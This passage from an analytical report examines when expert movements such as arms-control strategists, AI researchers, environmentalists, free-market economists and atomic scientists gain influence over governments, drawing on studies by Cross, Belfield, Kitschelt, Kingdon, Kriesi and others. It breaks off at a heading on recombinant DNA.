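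The treaty also appealed to people who had no interest in the theory of stability. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims governments pursue through arms control: reducing weapons, making war less likely by keeping the balance stable, and gaining an advantage over a rival. It argues that the ABM Treaty's creators and supporters served all three over the treaty's lifetime, and that successful agreements have usually served more than one. A senator could vote for the treaty as a step toward disarmament, and an official could defend it as a good deal for the United States.

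Adler's case is therefore strong evidence that experts supplied the idea behind the treaty and weaker evidence that they caused governments to adopt it. The best reply to the objection is that American officials' choice of advisers can't explain why Soviet leaders came to accept an argument that Kosygin had rejected. But those leaders may also have feared that American engineers would win a race to build defences. The experts' view also didn't last. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 under President George W. Bush, who wanted missile defences and had advisers who agreed with him.

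### Cross's five conditions

Later researchers asked why some experts persuade governments and others don't. The political scientist Anthony Zito collected their findings, and Cross condensed them into five groups of conditions. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, then asked whether AI researchers met these conditions and would continue to meet them.

| Condition | Experts are more persuasive when | Belfield's view of AI researchers in 2020 |
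|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The issue is new, complex or politically prominent, or officials are unhappy with existing policy. | Met. The issue would become less new but stay complex. |
| Political opportunity | They can reach the top decision-makers and anticipate what other players will do. | Met. Access would continue. |
| Phase | They shape the terms of a debate before anyone decides, or work on its technical stages. | Met. The terms would harden and the issue might become more political. |
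| Coalition | Rival networks are less united, and the experts share high professional standing. | Largely met. Future unity was in doubt. |
| Coherence of the field | There are respected numbers, the problem concerns natural systems more than social ones, and the experts' goals fit existing institutions. | Met. Data would improve, but would stay scarce on the harm done by autonomous weapons. |

Cross summarised other people's findings without testing them, and most came from single-case studies. The five conditions are not weighted, so a reader cannot tell from them whether a government would let in a group that meets only three. The conditions can also conflict. When an issue becomes politically prominent, experts may get a meeting with the minister, but the decision may move out of the technical committee where they did best.

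Zito chose to study acid rain policy in the European Union as a case that should have been easy for experts, since EU institutions offer many points of entry and value new ideas. But the same institutions gave opponents many chances to stop a proposal. Cross reports that Zito concluded experts were most likely to have influence early, when nobody yet knew what a change would cost, existing policy was unclear and a crisis had unsettled officials.

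Cross also records criticism of the whole approach. David Toke and Ronald Krebs thought scholars too readily assumed that experts could reach decision-makers. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argued that experts end up in political coalitions, bargaining like everyone else, so their knowledge alone doesn't explain their success.

In her survey, Cross adds her own hypothesis that experts are more persuasive when training, personal relationships and professional standards bind them together, because officials tend to trust a group whose members agree. These ties can also help members settle their initial disagreements. She proposed that researchers test the hypothesis by comparing several expert groups.

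### What happened to Belfield's forecasts

AI researchers and their allies had noticed the resemblance to arms control. *The emergence of cooperation*, a post on the effective altruism forum, recommends Adler's article and describes his scientists and strategists as "in many ways similar" to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good. Belfield noted that some scholars doubted whether AI researchers were united enough to play a similar role.

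He belonged to the community he was writing about, as a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He defined it broadly, to include researchers, engineers, students and campaigners, so his judgements cover more than the AI safety community. His main examples of the broader community's influence on governments were about autonomous weapons and official AI strategies. A 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons eventually drew 4,500 signatures from AI and robotics researchers, and campaigners helped put such weapons on the agenda of United Nations talks. AI researchers also contributed to more than 30 national and international strategies.

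Belfield changed "natural systems" to "technical systems" in the list, and one of his judgements depends on that change. The research that Cross summarised found that experts do better on natural systems, such as the environment, than on social ones. AI is technical, but many of the disputes are about its effects on work, policing and war, where experts have less settled knowledge. Under the original wording, AI researchers might well have failed this part of the test.

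His forecast about access has held up. In November 2023 the British government invited researchers and the heads of AI companies to an international summit on AI safety. He was partly right about novelty. He thought the sense of crisis might fade as the issue became familiar, but added that technical breakthroughs, including in language models, could keep creating new policy problems. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 did create new ones.

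The European Union offers some support for the claim that early involvement matters. In 2020 Belfield reported strong signals from an EU commissioner that future regulation would build on the work of a group of 52 experts from universities, civil society and industry. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, cites that group's ethics guidelines in its preamble. But its binding rules resulted from three years of bargaining among EU institutions and member states, so the experts had more influence on the law's language than on what it finally required.

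His doubts about unity were justified. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Yann LeCun, who had shared computing's highest award with them, publicly dismissed such fears. Governments kept consulting people on both sides, which counts somewhat against Cross's hypothesis, at least about access. Unity may still affect what experts achieve once governments consult them.

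Belfield was too hopeful about the campaign against autonomous weapons. He thought its prospects looked like those of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions at a similar stage. Each of those won a treaty about five years after it began, but the campaign against autonomous weapons began in 2013 and still had no treaty by the end of 2025. The UN forum for the talks works by consensus, so one government can block a result. Both earlier campaigns got their treaties by leaving that forum and negotiating with willing governments.

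Belfield also argued that AI researchers had power over governments through their jobs, because their skills were scarce and armed forces wanted them. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield described employees as a veto player, meaning someone who must agree before anything can change. He warned that the people who favoured working with armed forces might prove more united, and they did. The employees' veto depended on their managers respecting it, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. That July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

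### Open institutions and capable states

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt treated access as a feature of countries. In a 1986 article, he compared movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany during the 1970s and early 1980s. The movements had similar complaints about the same technology at about the same time, so differences in what they did and achieved might come from their countries' political systems.

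Kitschelt asked how open each system was to new demands, based on factors such as the number of parties, the independence of the legislature and the ties between interest groups and the executive. He also asked how well each state could carry out its policies, which depended on how centralised it was, how much control it had over the economy and how far courts could interfere.

| Country | Open to new demands? | Able to carry out policy? | What the movement mostly did | Effect on nuclear policy |
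|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Worked through parties and a referendum | A decision to phase out nuclear power |
| United States | Yes | No | Lobbied, intervened in licensing and went to court | Delay and stalemate |
| West Germany | No | No | Occupied sites and demonstrated, but also sued | Delay and stalemate |
| France | No | Yes | Demonstrated, sometimes violently | Very little |

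An expert group that wants to stop something may do well in a state that struggles to carry out its own policies, because it can use courts and licensing boards to cause delay. But if the group wants the government to build something new, such as an inspectorate, it needs a state that can carry out its plans. France was the worst case for outsiders, but it might have been the best for an engineer already inside the ministry.

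Kitschelt had only one country for each combination, so some other national difference could explain each result. American utilities, for example, also cancelled reactors because costs had risen and demand for electricity had grown less than they expected. Sweden didn't carry out its decision to close all its reactors by 2010. Most were still running that year, when its parliament voted to allow replacements. The anti-nuclear movements were also much larger than an insular expert movement. Kitschelt's scheme explains which governments were open to these large movements, but a small group with the right contacts may get access to a government that was closed to them.

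### A sudden event and a proposal already written

A country's institutions change slowly, but governments sometimes take up within weeks an idea they have ignored for years. John Kingdon tried to explain this in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), using 247 interviews with people in and around the American federal government and 23 case studies, mostly in health and transport.

Kingdon described three largely independent processes: problems gain and lose attention, specialists develop and discard proposals, and political conditions change with elections, the national mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window opens when an event or a political change gives advocates a chance to attach a proposal to a problem while politicians are receptive. It may close soon afterwards because attention shifts, officials leave, or nobody has a workable proposal.

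Most of the experts' work therefore happens before the policy window opens. In Kingdon's account, specialists circulate ideas among themselves for years, and the proposals that survive tend to be technically feasible, affordable and compatible with the values of the people who must accept them. An insular movement can do this work well, and may have a bill ready when an agency does not.

The American drug law of 1962 shows how this can happen. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, and medical researchers testified that companies sold drugs without good evidence that they worked. By June 1962 other senators had weakened his bill. In July newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in Europe, had nearly reached the American market. By October Congress had passed a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective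 as well as safe. The thalidomide scandal was about safety, but researchers had already proposed the effectiveness requirement, so Congress could pass it at the same time.

Haas and Kingdon both emphasize sudden events, but for different reasons. In Haas's theory, the event makes officials doubt their understanding, so they ask experts to explain what is happening. In Kingdon's, it makes officials want to be seen acting, so they turn to whatever proposal is ready. The thalidomide case looks more like Kingdon's theory, because the reformers' diagnosis had hardly changed since the hearings. The difference affects how a movement would prepare, since officials would want a trusted adviser under Haas's theory and a draft bill under Kingdon's.

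Policy windows are easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. Nobody could have planned for the thalidomide scandal, for example, though historians can say that it opened one. Kingdon's evidence also comes from a single country with an unusually fragmented government, where supporters of a proposal that fails in one committee can often take it to another.

### Where the state controls the other channels

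In the countries Kitschelt studied, a group that officials ignored could sue, march or start a party. Most of these options were closed to Chinese environmentalists. In work published in 2007 and 2008, the social scientist Peter Ho used the term "embedded activism" for the way they built ties with officials and the Communist Party, presented themselves as helpful and unpolitical, and avoided anything that might look like organised opposition.

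China's registration rules encouraged activists to form ties with the state. A group that wanted to register as a social organisation needed an officially approved body to sponsor it, and the authorities could refuse a second group in the same field and area. Friends of Nature, one of the first national environmental groups, registered in 1994 under an academy of Chinese culture. Its founder, the historian Liang Congjie, was also a member of the country's main political advisory body. Ho argued that such ties restricted activists but also gave them influence they could not have had as outsiders.

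In China, divisions within the state gave experts an opening. In 2003 scientists, journalists and environmental groups opposed a plan for 13 dams on the Nu River in the south-west. The national environmental agency shared their concerns but was weak compared with the power companies and the provincial government. Some of its officials helped the campaigners, who could provide the publicity it needed but lacked its access. Premier Wen Jiabao suspended the plan in 2004.

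Embedded activism makes it harder to tell whether experts turned to the state by choice. A French physicist who joins a ministry has chosen it over other routes, but a Chinese ecologist who works with one may have had no other legal way to organise, so we can't infer much about his preferences from his ties to it. These ties also limit what a group can ask for, since its sponsor can withdraw support. Researchers mostly see the groups that officials tolerated, so they may overestimate how well embedded activism works. The Chinese government has tightened its control since Ho wrote, including through a law that placed foreign non-profits under police supervision from 2017.

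### Which conditions have the best evidence?

Institutional openness is the best-supported explanation, because Kitschelt compared similar movements in different political systems and found differences that are hard to explain by the movements' demands. Zito's work on the EU also supports it, though Zito warns that open institutions let opponents in too. The evidence still comes from only a handful of democracies.

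Timing matters almost as much. Kingdon's interviews and case studies, Zito's acid rain study and other research that Cross summarises all suggest that experts do best before positions harden, or when an event suddenly makes officials want a proposal. These researchers studied different subjects and used different theories, which makes their agreement more convincing.

More case studies support uncertainty than either of the other explanations, but they are weaker evidence. Nearly every new policy problem is uncertain, including the many on which officials consult nobody, so uncertainty explains little about why some experts get in and others don't. Whether the experts' ideas fit what officials already want might explain more, and the ABM case suggests that this fit matters. But it is hard to measure, because experts who succeed may have changed what officials want.

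Ho's account is good evidence about Chinese environmental groups in the 1990s and 2000s, but extending it to other countries, or even to China today, would be risky. The idea that unity helps experts gain access has the weakest support. Cross proposed it as a hypothesis, and governments kept listening to both American arms control strategists and AI researchers after each group had split publicly.

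## What keeps expert movements inside their own circles?

Some expert movements never ask a government for anything, so they never learn whether it would listen. Their members may think that politics would damage their science, or that it is too early to ask for a law. Others ask without success and look for another way to bring about change.

### Four ways a movement organisation can change

Kriesi (1996), in *The organizational structure of new social movements in a political context*, argued that a movement organisation could change in at least four directions. He classified organisations by whether they aim their work at the authorities or at their own members and clients, and by whether their members take part directly. An older view, which sociologists trace to Max Weber and Robert Michels, held that as any movement organisation ages, a few leaders take control, its goals become more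 moderate, and its staff come to care most about keeping it alive.

| | Members take part directly | Members do not take part directly |
|---|---|---|
| **Aimed at the authorities** | Radicalisation: the organisation puts ever more of its effort into protest. | Institutionalisation: it comes to resemble a party or an interest group. |
| **Aimed at members or clients** | Involution: it becomes a club or a self-help group. | Commercialisation: it becomes a business that sells services. |

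Suppose some statisticians form a group to make drug trials more reliable. If the group becomes a permanent adviser to the drug regulator, it has institutionalised. If it organises a boycott of government trials until the rules change, it has radicalised. If it comes to depend on fees from companies for designing their trials, it has commercialised. If its annual meeting becomes mainly a reunion for old friends, it has undergone involution. Commercialisation and involution both lead away from the state, and a group can drift into either without anyone deciding to give up on politics.

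Kriesi's scheme needs an adjustment for experts. He defines a movement organisation as one that already mobilises people to get something from the authorities, so in his account involution is a retreat from politics. Specialists often start with something closer to a club, which has no political goal to retreat from and stays that way unless something gives it one.

Kriesi had data on 114 organisations in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland, mostly from 1988 and 1989. He expected movements that wanted a particular public good, such as the ecology movement, to institutionalise, and movements built around a shared identity, such as the gay movement, to turn inward or commercialise. The results supported these expectations, but he warned that many figures were missing or estimated and that he had studied only the most important organisations. He also had no direct measure of whether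 their goals had changed, so he relied partly on where their money came from.

However, public funding can be a misleading sign of whether a movement aims to influence policy. Outside Switzerland, the gay organisations got 14 per cent of their revenue from public subsidies and the peace organisations only 2 per cent, although the peace movement existed to change government policy. Kriesi attributes the support for gay organisations to the AIDS crisis, when governments turned to them for help in reaching people at risk.

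Small size is also an obstacle. Among 72 of Kriesi's organisations, the number of paid staff rose with membership (a correlation of 0.68) and with financial resources (0.64). He argues that officials prefer to deal with organisations that work as they do, with formal procedures and professional staff. About a quarter of his organisations had no paid staff, and a club of specialists may have none either. The country matters too, since 44 per cent of the Dutch organisations counted the authorities among their allies and none of the French ones did.

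### Scientists who kept politics out of their societies

Members of a scientific society may agree on methods but on very little else. Haraway (1975), in *The Transformation of the Left in Science*, describes the British Association for the Advancement of Science and its American counterpart as loose structures that link many fields and people with very different political opinions. She argues that these associations have little power within the state but represent science to the public. This public role makes an association's name useful to activists and gives members who disagree with them a reason to object.

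During the Vietnam War, American physicists argued over whether their professional society should take positions on public issues. In 1967 the magazine *Physics Today* declined to print a letter about the war by Charles Schwartz, a physicist at Berkeley. He then proposed letting members of the American Physical Society vote on resolutions about public issues, but the members rejected the idea in 1968. Early the next year Schwartz and others started a separate group, which grew into Science for the People.

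The sociologist Kelly Moore showed in *Organizing Integrity* (1996) that other scientists had reached the same solution. Between 1955 and 1975 they founded groups such as the Scientists' Institute for Public Information and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which could do political work that might have divided a discipline. Physicists who disagreed about the war could still meet as physicists, and the public could still see science as united and objective.

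A norm of neutrality may therefore move activism elsewhere without stopping it. In 1969, some physicists were campaigning against missile defence, although anyone who looked only at the American Physical Society might have concluded that physicists avoided politics. But Moore studied organisations that scientists succeeded in founding, so we can't learn from them how many other scientists kept quiet to protect their careers.

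The separate organisations also disagreed about how political to be. Scientists and other residents of St Louis founded the Committee for Nuclear Information in 1958 to tell the public about radioactive fallout. The committee collected children's milk teeth to measure the fallout but took no position on whether nuclear tests should stop. Members of Science for the People rejected that kind of restraint and disrupted scientific meetings. Moore argues in *Disrupting Science* (2009) that scientists weakened their own authority even as they invented new forms of political action, so colleagues had some reason for fearing the effects of activism.

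The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel were less worried in their 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*. They asked why a government spokesman could invoke his agency's expertise while a critic could not invoke a university or a scientific society. Once people accept that neither side has a monopoly on truth, they can debate the merits of each case. This is a good answer to an official who tells scientists to stay out of politics, but it doesn't help a society whose members disagree, because they still have to decide who may speak for it.

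### A private substitute for law

Campaigners who fail to persuade governments can look for someone else to enforce their rules. The best-documented example is sustainable forestry. In the late 1980s, environmentalists in Europe and the United States organised boycotts of tropical timber, and some small woodworking firms wanted a credible way to show that their wood came from well-managed forests. These firms joined foresters, environmental groups and a few retailers in creating the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. The FSC sets standards for logging, independent auditors check whether a forest meets them, and companies can sell wood from forests that pass under the FSC's label.

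In *Rules without Rights*, Bartley links the FSC's rise to the failure of two other efforts by environmental groups. They had asked governments to act through the International Tropical Timber Organization and had pushed for a binding forest convention at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. In *Certified Globalization* (2004), Bartley argues that the conservation organisation WWF and other groups made certification a core project mainly after Rio.

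In 1992 Austria's parliament restricted imports of tropical timber, but the law soon faced a challenge under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on world trade. The government rescinded it and gave about $1.2 million to the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). Trade rules did not apply directly to private companies, so a furniture retailer could still insist on certified wood.

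The closed routes help to explain why large organisations backed certification, but not where the idea came from. The Rainforest Alliance, an American non-profit organisation, had already certified teak plantations on Java in 1990, two years before the Rio summit. A lack of followers doesn't explain why the campaigners turned to companies either, since WWF had 130,000 members in Switzerland alone in 1989, by Kriesi's count. The foresters and certifiers who designed the scheme resembled an insular expert movement more than the groups that promoted it did.

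Foundations paid for much of the work. The MacArthur Foundation's *Forest Stewardship Council* grant list begins with $100,000 in 1992 to establish an international organisation to monitor certification. The Ford Foundation's *Managing a Funder Collaborative* describes how Ford grantmaker Fran Korten brought other American donors into the effort. Eventually 35 to 40 organisations took part. At the end of each three-day meeting, the donors met privately, went through 10 to 20 problems one at a time and discussed what each donor could fund. One participant estimated that foundations had started or funded 10 to 15 institutions.

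The donors also had to create demand for certified wood. According to the Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *Sustainable Forestry*, the fund and the MacArthur Foundation supported a buyers' group in 1997 to interest companies in buying the wood. Activists meanwhile ran campaigns against retailers such as The Home Depot. Donors have paid for lobbying in other cases, but here they helped build an alternative to a law.

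Private forest certification grew quickly but had mixed results. Forest Stewardship Council certification covered 22 million hectares in 2001 and more than 160 million by 2012, about 7.5 per cent of eligible forest. Much of the early growth was in countries such as Sweden and Poland, where forest managers were already close to meeting the standards. On Java, the Rainforest Alliance suspended the state forestry company's certificates after violent clashes between its armed guards and villagers. Bartley concludes that private rules for land and labour have mostly failed to produce meaningful sustainability or fairness.

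Governments later took on part of the job. A European Union regulation, in force from 2013, bars illegally produced timber from sale in the EU (Mongabay, 2024). Bartley (2014), in *Transnational governance and the re‐centered state*, presents the new timber rules as an example of a move from voluntary standards toward mandatory legal compliance. But legal timber isn't necessarily sustainable. Where a country's forest law is weak, a logger can obey it and still fall well short of the FSC's standards, so the new laws did only part of what campaigners had wanted in 1992.

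### Engineers who refused politics

The forest campaigners would have accepted a treaty if they could have got one. The leaders of Technocracy Inc. thought engineers should run North America but refused to seek power through politics.

Technocracy Inc. grew out of a New York circle around Howard Scott, who presented himself as an engineer. In 1932 Scott and Walter Rautenstrauch, a professor of engineering at Columbia University, led a committee surveying energy and production in North America. American newspapers gave it enormous attention that winter. The committee broke up in January 1933, and Scott set up Technocracy Inc. later that year.

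Scott argued that machines were replacing workers so fast that wages could no longer buy what industry produced. He expected the system of prices and money to collapse. Engineers would then manage the continent's industries, measure costs in energy and give every adult an equal share of the output. People would receive energy certificates that they could spend but not save or trade. M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist later famous for his theory of peak oil, wrote much of the organisation's study course.

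If the system was going to collapse anyway, campaigning for a law or running for Congress had little point. Technocracy Inc. put up no candidates and barred politicians from membership. The historian William Akin, in *Technocracy and the American Dream* (1977), blamed the movement's decline on its failure to work out a political theory of how change would come about. Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal probably contributed too, by giving people worried about the Depression something else to support after he took office in March 1933.

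The movement kept going for decades after most newspapers had lost interest. Members wore grey suits, gave lectures and worked through the study course, which looks a lot like involution. Many of them weren't engineers, so the organisation had become less exclusive without turning to the state. During the Second World War it did campaign for the US government to conscript industry and wealth as well as men, but it did not become a lobby.

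### Economists who decided to wait

The economist Friedrich Hayek wanted to change what governments did but thought it was a mistake to start with politicians. At the end of the Second World War, many Western European governments were extending their control over the economy, and supporters of free markets had lost much of their influence. In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), Hayek told these supporters to win over intellectuals first.

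Hayek used "intellectuals" to mean people who pass on ideas they did not originate, such as journalists, teachers, clergy and novelists. They decide which theories the public hears about and which experts it takes seriously. Hayek claimed that wherever socialism had gained political power, its ideas had already been spreading among intellectuals for a long time. He thought that once intellectuals accepted a set of ideas, politicians would eventually act on them.

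Hayek also argued against being practical too soon. In his view, free-market economists who proposed only what politicians might accept were taking current opinion as given, and so did nothing to change it. Socialists had been willing to describe an ideal society, and he thought this was why their ideas had attracted so many intellectuals. He wanted his own side to have a utopia too, even if no government would adopt it soon.

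The obvious drawback of waiting was that other people were making policy in the meantime. The British government nationalised the coal mines in 1947 and the railways in 1948. A free-market economist who spent those years talking to philosophers had no effect on either decision. Hayek would presumably reply that the economist couldn't have stopped the nationalisations anyway.

In April 1947 Hayek brought 39 people together at Mont Pèlerin, Switzerland, for the meeting that founded the Mont Pelerin Society. Most were economists, with some historians, philosophers and journalists. New members could join only by invitation, the discussions were private, and an American foundation, the Volker Fund, paid for the Americans to attend. The society was therefore insular in its membership, its audience and much of its funding. The founders wrote in their statement of aims that they did not want to conduct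 propaganda and would not align with any party.

Hayek gave similar advice to individuals. The British businessman Antony Fisher later recalled that he told Hayek he was thinking of entering politics, and that Hayek advised him to try to influence intellectuals instead. Fisher founded the Institute of Economic Affairs in London in 1955. It published work for teachers, students and journalists, and in the 1970s Margaret Thatcher and her colleague Keith Joseph took up many of its ideas. The Mont Pelerin Society could stay out of politics partly because organisations like the institute took its members' ideas to a wider audience.

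Thatcher became prime minister in 1979, 30 years after Hayek's essay, which fits his view that ideas take about a generation to reach politics. But high inflation and unemployment in the 1970s had also discredited existing policies. Politicians might have looked for alternatives even without decades of preparation, although fewer would have been worked out in detail. It's hard to separate the effect of the long campaign from that of the crisis.

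Some people in Hayek's circle also didn't wait to enter government. Luigi Einaudi became president of Italy in 1948, and Ludwig Erhard was West Germany's economics minister from 1949 to 1963. Both belonged to the Mont Pelerin Society, which kept its distance from governments but left its members free to join them.

### The National Woman's Party never left Congress

In all these cases, the movements kept away from the state while they stayed inside their own circles, at least for a time. The National Woman's Party in the United States, by contrast, was a closed circle that lobbied constantly. Its members had campaigned for women's right to vote, which the country adopted in 1920, and then for an Equal Rights Amendment to the constitution, which first came before Congress in 1923.

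Johsua's *Abeyance structure* traces that term to a 1989 article by the sociologist Verta Taylor on the party's later years. Taylor used "abeyance" for the way a movement survives a hostile period and keeps something alive for the next wave of activism. She found that an organisation could do this if it was exclusive and centralised, had strongly committed members who stayed for a long time, and had a culture of its own that held them together.

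The party had about 60,000 members in the last years of the suffrage campaign. By 1945 it had around 4,000, and by 1952 only 1,400, of whom 200 were active. Hostility to feminism contributed to the decline, and a widely read 1947 book described feminists as neurotics responsible for America's social problems. But the leaders also preferred to keep the party small. Many members were well-off, educated women, and one wrote that they were an "elect body" and that a mass appeal would not bring in the right kind of woman. Other members complained that Alice Paul, the party's dominant figure, ran it as an autocrat, and the party lost members in disputes over whether to expand.

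All this time the party kept lobbying from its headquarters near the Capitol, where members could live while they visited congressional offices. In 1946 the amendment won a 39–35 majority in the Senate, short of the two-thirds it needed. The Senate passed it in 1950 and 1953, but added a clause protecting special labour laws for women, which the party thought defeated the amendment's purpose.

The party's contacts proved useful in 1964, when Congress was debating a ban on racial discrimination in employment. Party members asked Howard Smith, a Virginia congressman who opposed the civil rights bill but had long supported the Equal Rights Amendment, to add the word "sex". He did, and the House approved the change by 168 to 133. Taylor also credits the party with helping to bring about President Kennedy's Commission on the Status of Women in 1961. If so, it did this partly by provoking opponents,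 because Esther Peterson, the official behind the commission, opposed the Equal Rights Amendment and wanted an alternative to it.

The National Woman's Party turned to the state before it became small, and it grew more closed while still targeting the state. This doesn't fit a simple story in which specialists begin by talking among themselves, then discover politics and open up as they approach the government. The party doesn't easily fit Kriesi's scheme either, because it used the same house as a lobbying office and as something like a club.

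Unlike toxicologists, most of the party's members had no specialist knowledge that officials needed. Their experience is still relevant to expert movements because a few hundred committed people with good contacts kept a demand before Congress for decades but couldn't win it alone. Congress passed the amendment only in 1972, after a mass women's movement had appeared, and too few states ratified it before the deadline.

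### Unable, unwilling or waiting?

It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a movement that keeps away from the state is unable to engage with it, unwilling to, or waiting for a better time. Members' explanations may not settle the question. Some may decide that politics is a waste of time because they can't get a meeting with a minister. Others may dislike politics but say that they are only being patient. Documents written before the first rejection are more reliable than interviews given years later.

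A movement that wants to turn to the state but can't should leave a record of attempts, such as draft bills that never passed. Its members should also go back to the government when an obstacle disappears. Environmental groups made such an attempt when they asked for a forest convention before committing to certification. It is harder to show that they went back, since governments might have passed the later timber laws for their own reasons. It would help to know how many of the same people and organisations worked on both the convention and the timber laws.

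Refusal is easiest to recognise when someone offers access and the movement turns it down. A rule that limits political activity is also good evidence, especially if members follow it when breaking it would benefit them. The physicists' vote of 1968 shows that most of those who voted didn't want their society to take political positions, but they may not have objected to politics itself, since a physicist could vote against Schwartz's proposal and then join a separate campaign. Anyone explaining why some AI researchers stay out of policy would also need to distinguish what an organisation refuses to do from what its members do elsewhere.

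A movement that is waiting should be able to say what it is waiting for, and it should be spending money or time to prepare. Hayek set out his reasons decades before Thatcher took office, and his allies built institutes in the meantime, so their claim to have been waiting is fairly convincing. But his condition was so vague that nobody could say when enough intellectuals had changed their minds, and his followers could have gone on waiting forever without admitting that the plan had failed. Scott and the technocrats also expected their moment to come, but they were waiting for the political system to collapse rather than for a chance to work through it.

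The best test would be to offer each movement real access to government and see what it did. The movements that are hardest to classify have rarely received such an offer, because officials seldom invite in people who aren't useful to them.

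## What happened when earlier expert movements turned to the state?

Technocracy Inc. refused to seek power through politics, and the Mont Pelerin Society kept its distance from governments. Four other groups of specialists went to Washington: physicists who had built the atomic bomb in 1945, biologists who had moved genes between species in the 1970s, and, in the 1990s, advocates of molecular nanotechnology and advocates of civil liberties for computer users. Officials listened to all four groups, but the groups went for different reasons and got very different results.

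### The atomic scientists

Scientists in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began with private appeals. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes a petition that some of them sent to President Truman in July 1945. They argued that the United States could not justify an atomic attack on Japan unless it had first published detailed peace terms and given the Japanese a chance to surrender. Truman appears not to have seen the petition before the bombs fell.

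After the surrender, the scientists began to organise. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, about 60 people met on 20 August. Ten days later about 500 met and founded an association. *Who was Willy Higinbotham?* (Schletter, 2015) gathers the recollections of its first chairman, a physicist who had worked on the electronics for the first nuclear test. The association said there was no secret, because scientists anywhere could work out how to build a bomb. It also said that there was no defence against the bomb and that there had to be world control. Edward Teller would not endorse world control because he considered it a political conclusion, not a technical one. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, answered this objection by saying that you don't shout "fire" in a crowded theatre without telling people where the exits are.

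For two months the scientists said little in public, because the War Department had asked them not to. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding 2004), an undergraduate thesis, says this restraint ended on 3 October 1945, when the May-Johnson bill appeared. The bill would have put atomic energy under a powerful commission whose top posts could have gone to military officers. *December 1945* (Garisto 2021) gives the bill's maximum penalty for breaches of secrecy as ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, while *The May-Johnson Bill*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, puts the fine at $100,000.

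Many physicists thought the bill threatened their whole discipline. They also feared an arms race and expected a military agency to treat atomic energy mainly as a weapon. Since their professional interests and their public concerns led them to make the same demand, we can't tell from the campaign which mattered more.

Scientists who already advised the government mostly supported the bill or stayed out of the fight. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run wartime research, testified for it, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, found it acceptable. The campaigners were younger. Drueding reports that only six of the 23 delegates at their Washington office in November 1945 were 35 or older. They had distinguished allies, including the Nobel laureate Harold Urey, but because the best-connected scientists had the least need of a movement, the case doesn't fit well with Frickel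 and Gross's proposition that movements begin with high-status dissenters.

By the end of October, the project's four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. They founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary. As Lipsky's model would predict, a group that small needed the backing of larger organizations. It won support from the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of unions, among others. Andrew May, the bill's sponsor in the House, had allowed only one day of hearings, but he added another on 18 October, when Szilard testified. Before the end of November, Truman had withdrawn his support for the bill.

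The scientists' most useful ally was Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut. Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*, thinks McMahon saw atomic energy as a way to make his name. He chaired a special Senate committee, which took the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser and spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics from scientists. On 20 December he introduced his own bill, which, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, represented the views of the Manhattan Project scientists. This fits well with Haas's idea that uncertainty creates demand for experts, since the senators didn't understand the subject. But Bush and Conant were experts too, and McMahon's ambition helps explain why he preferred their critics.

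The bill changed a lot before it passed. In February 1946 General Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada to the press. Wellerstein argues that Groves wasn't very worried about the spies but found the story useful against opponents of secrecy. In April McMahon's committee gave the military an official role and added a strict secrecy clause for a new category of information called "restricted data". The House then amended the bill to require the FBI to investigate everyone with access to this information, and made death the maximum penalty for misusing it.

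The scientists' losses are visible in how the bill's wording changed. The December bill, quoted in a Y-12 National Security Complex history of the period, included the free dissemination of basic scientific information among its purposes. When the U.S. Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, that purpose had become a programme for the control of information. Truman signed the act on 1 August, and a civilian commission took over from the army at the start of 1947. The scientists had won civilian control, but the act's maximum penalty was harsher than that of the bill they had defeated.

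The atomic scientists failed entirely at international control, which they had wanted most. Their experience lobbying senators gave them no way to influence Stalin. Oppenheimer gave technical advice for a report, published in March 1946, that proposed putting the world's uranium under a United Nations agency. By September the American negotiator, Bernard Baruch, had told Truman that no agreement was in sight.

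Their political work also harmed scientists personally. From 1947, those who had been active in the movement or in other left-wing causes had growing trouble getting the security clearances they needed for their jobs. The House Committee on Un-American Activities accused Condon of associating with spies, and he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career, although nobody found him guilty of anything. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Early FAS and the FBI* recounts how the FBI built up a stack of folders on the Federation. Members received internal memos with instructions to separate their political opinions from scientific facts, which was close to what Teller had wanted in 1945. Drueding concludes that financial and political troubles had essentially shut the movement down by 1950, though the Federation survived.

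The historian Jessica Wang attributes part of this decline to a change of tactics. According to *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a Physics World review of her book, scientists won in 1946 because they organised public support, and they lost influence when anti-communist pressure drove them into private negotiations for limited goals. That seems plausible, but the same pressure might have defeated a public campaign too. The review adds that most American scientists kept working for the military or taking its research money, so they lost political influence without losing government support.

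### Recombinant DNA

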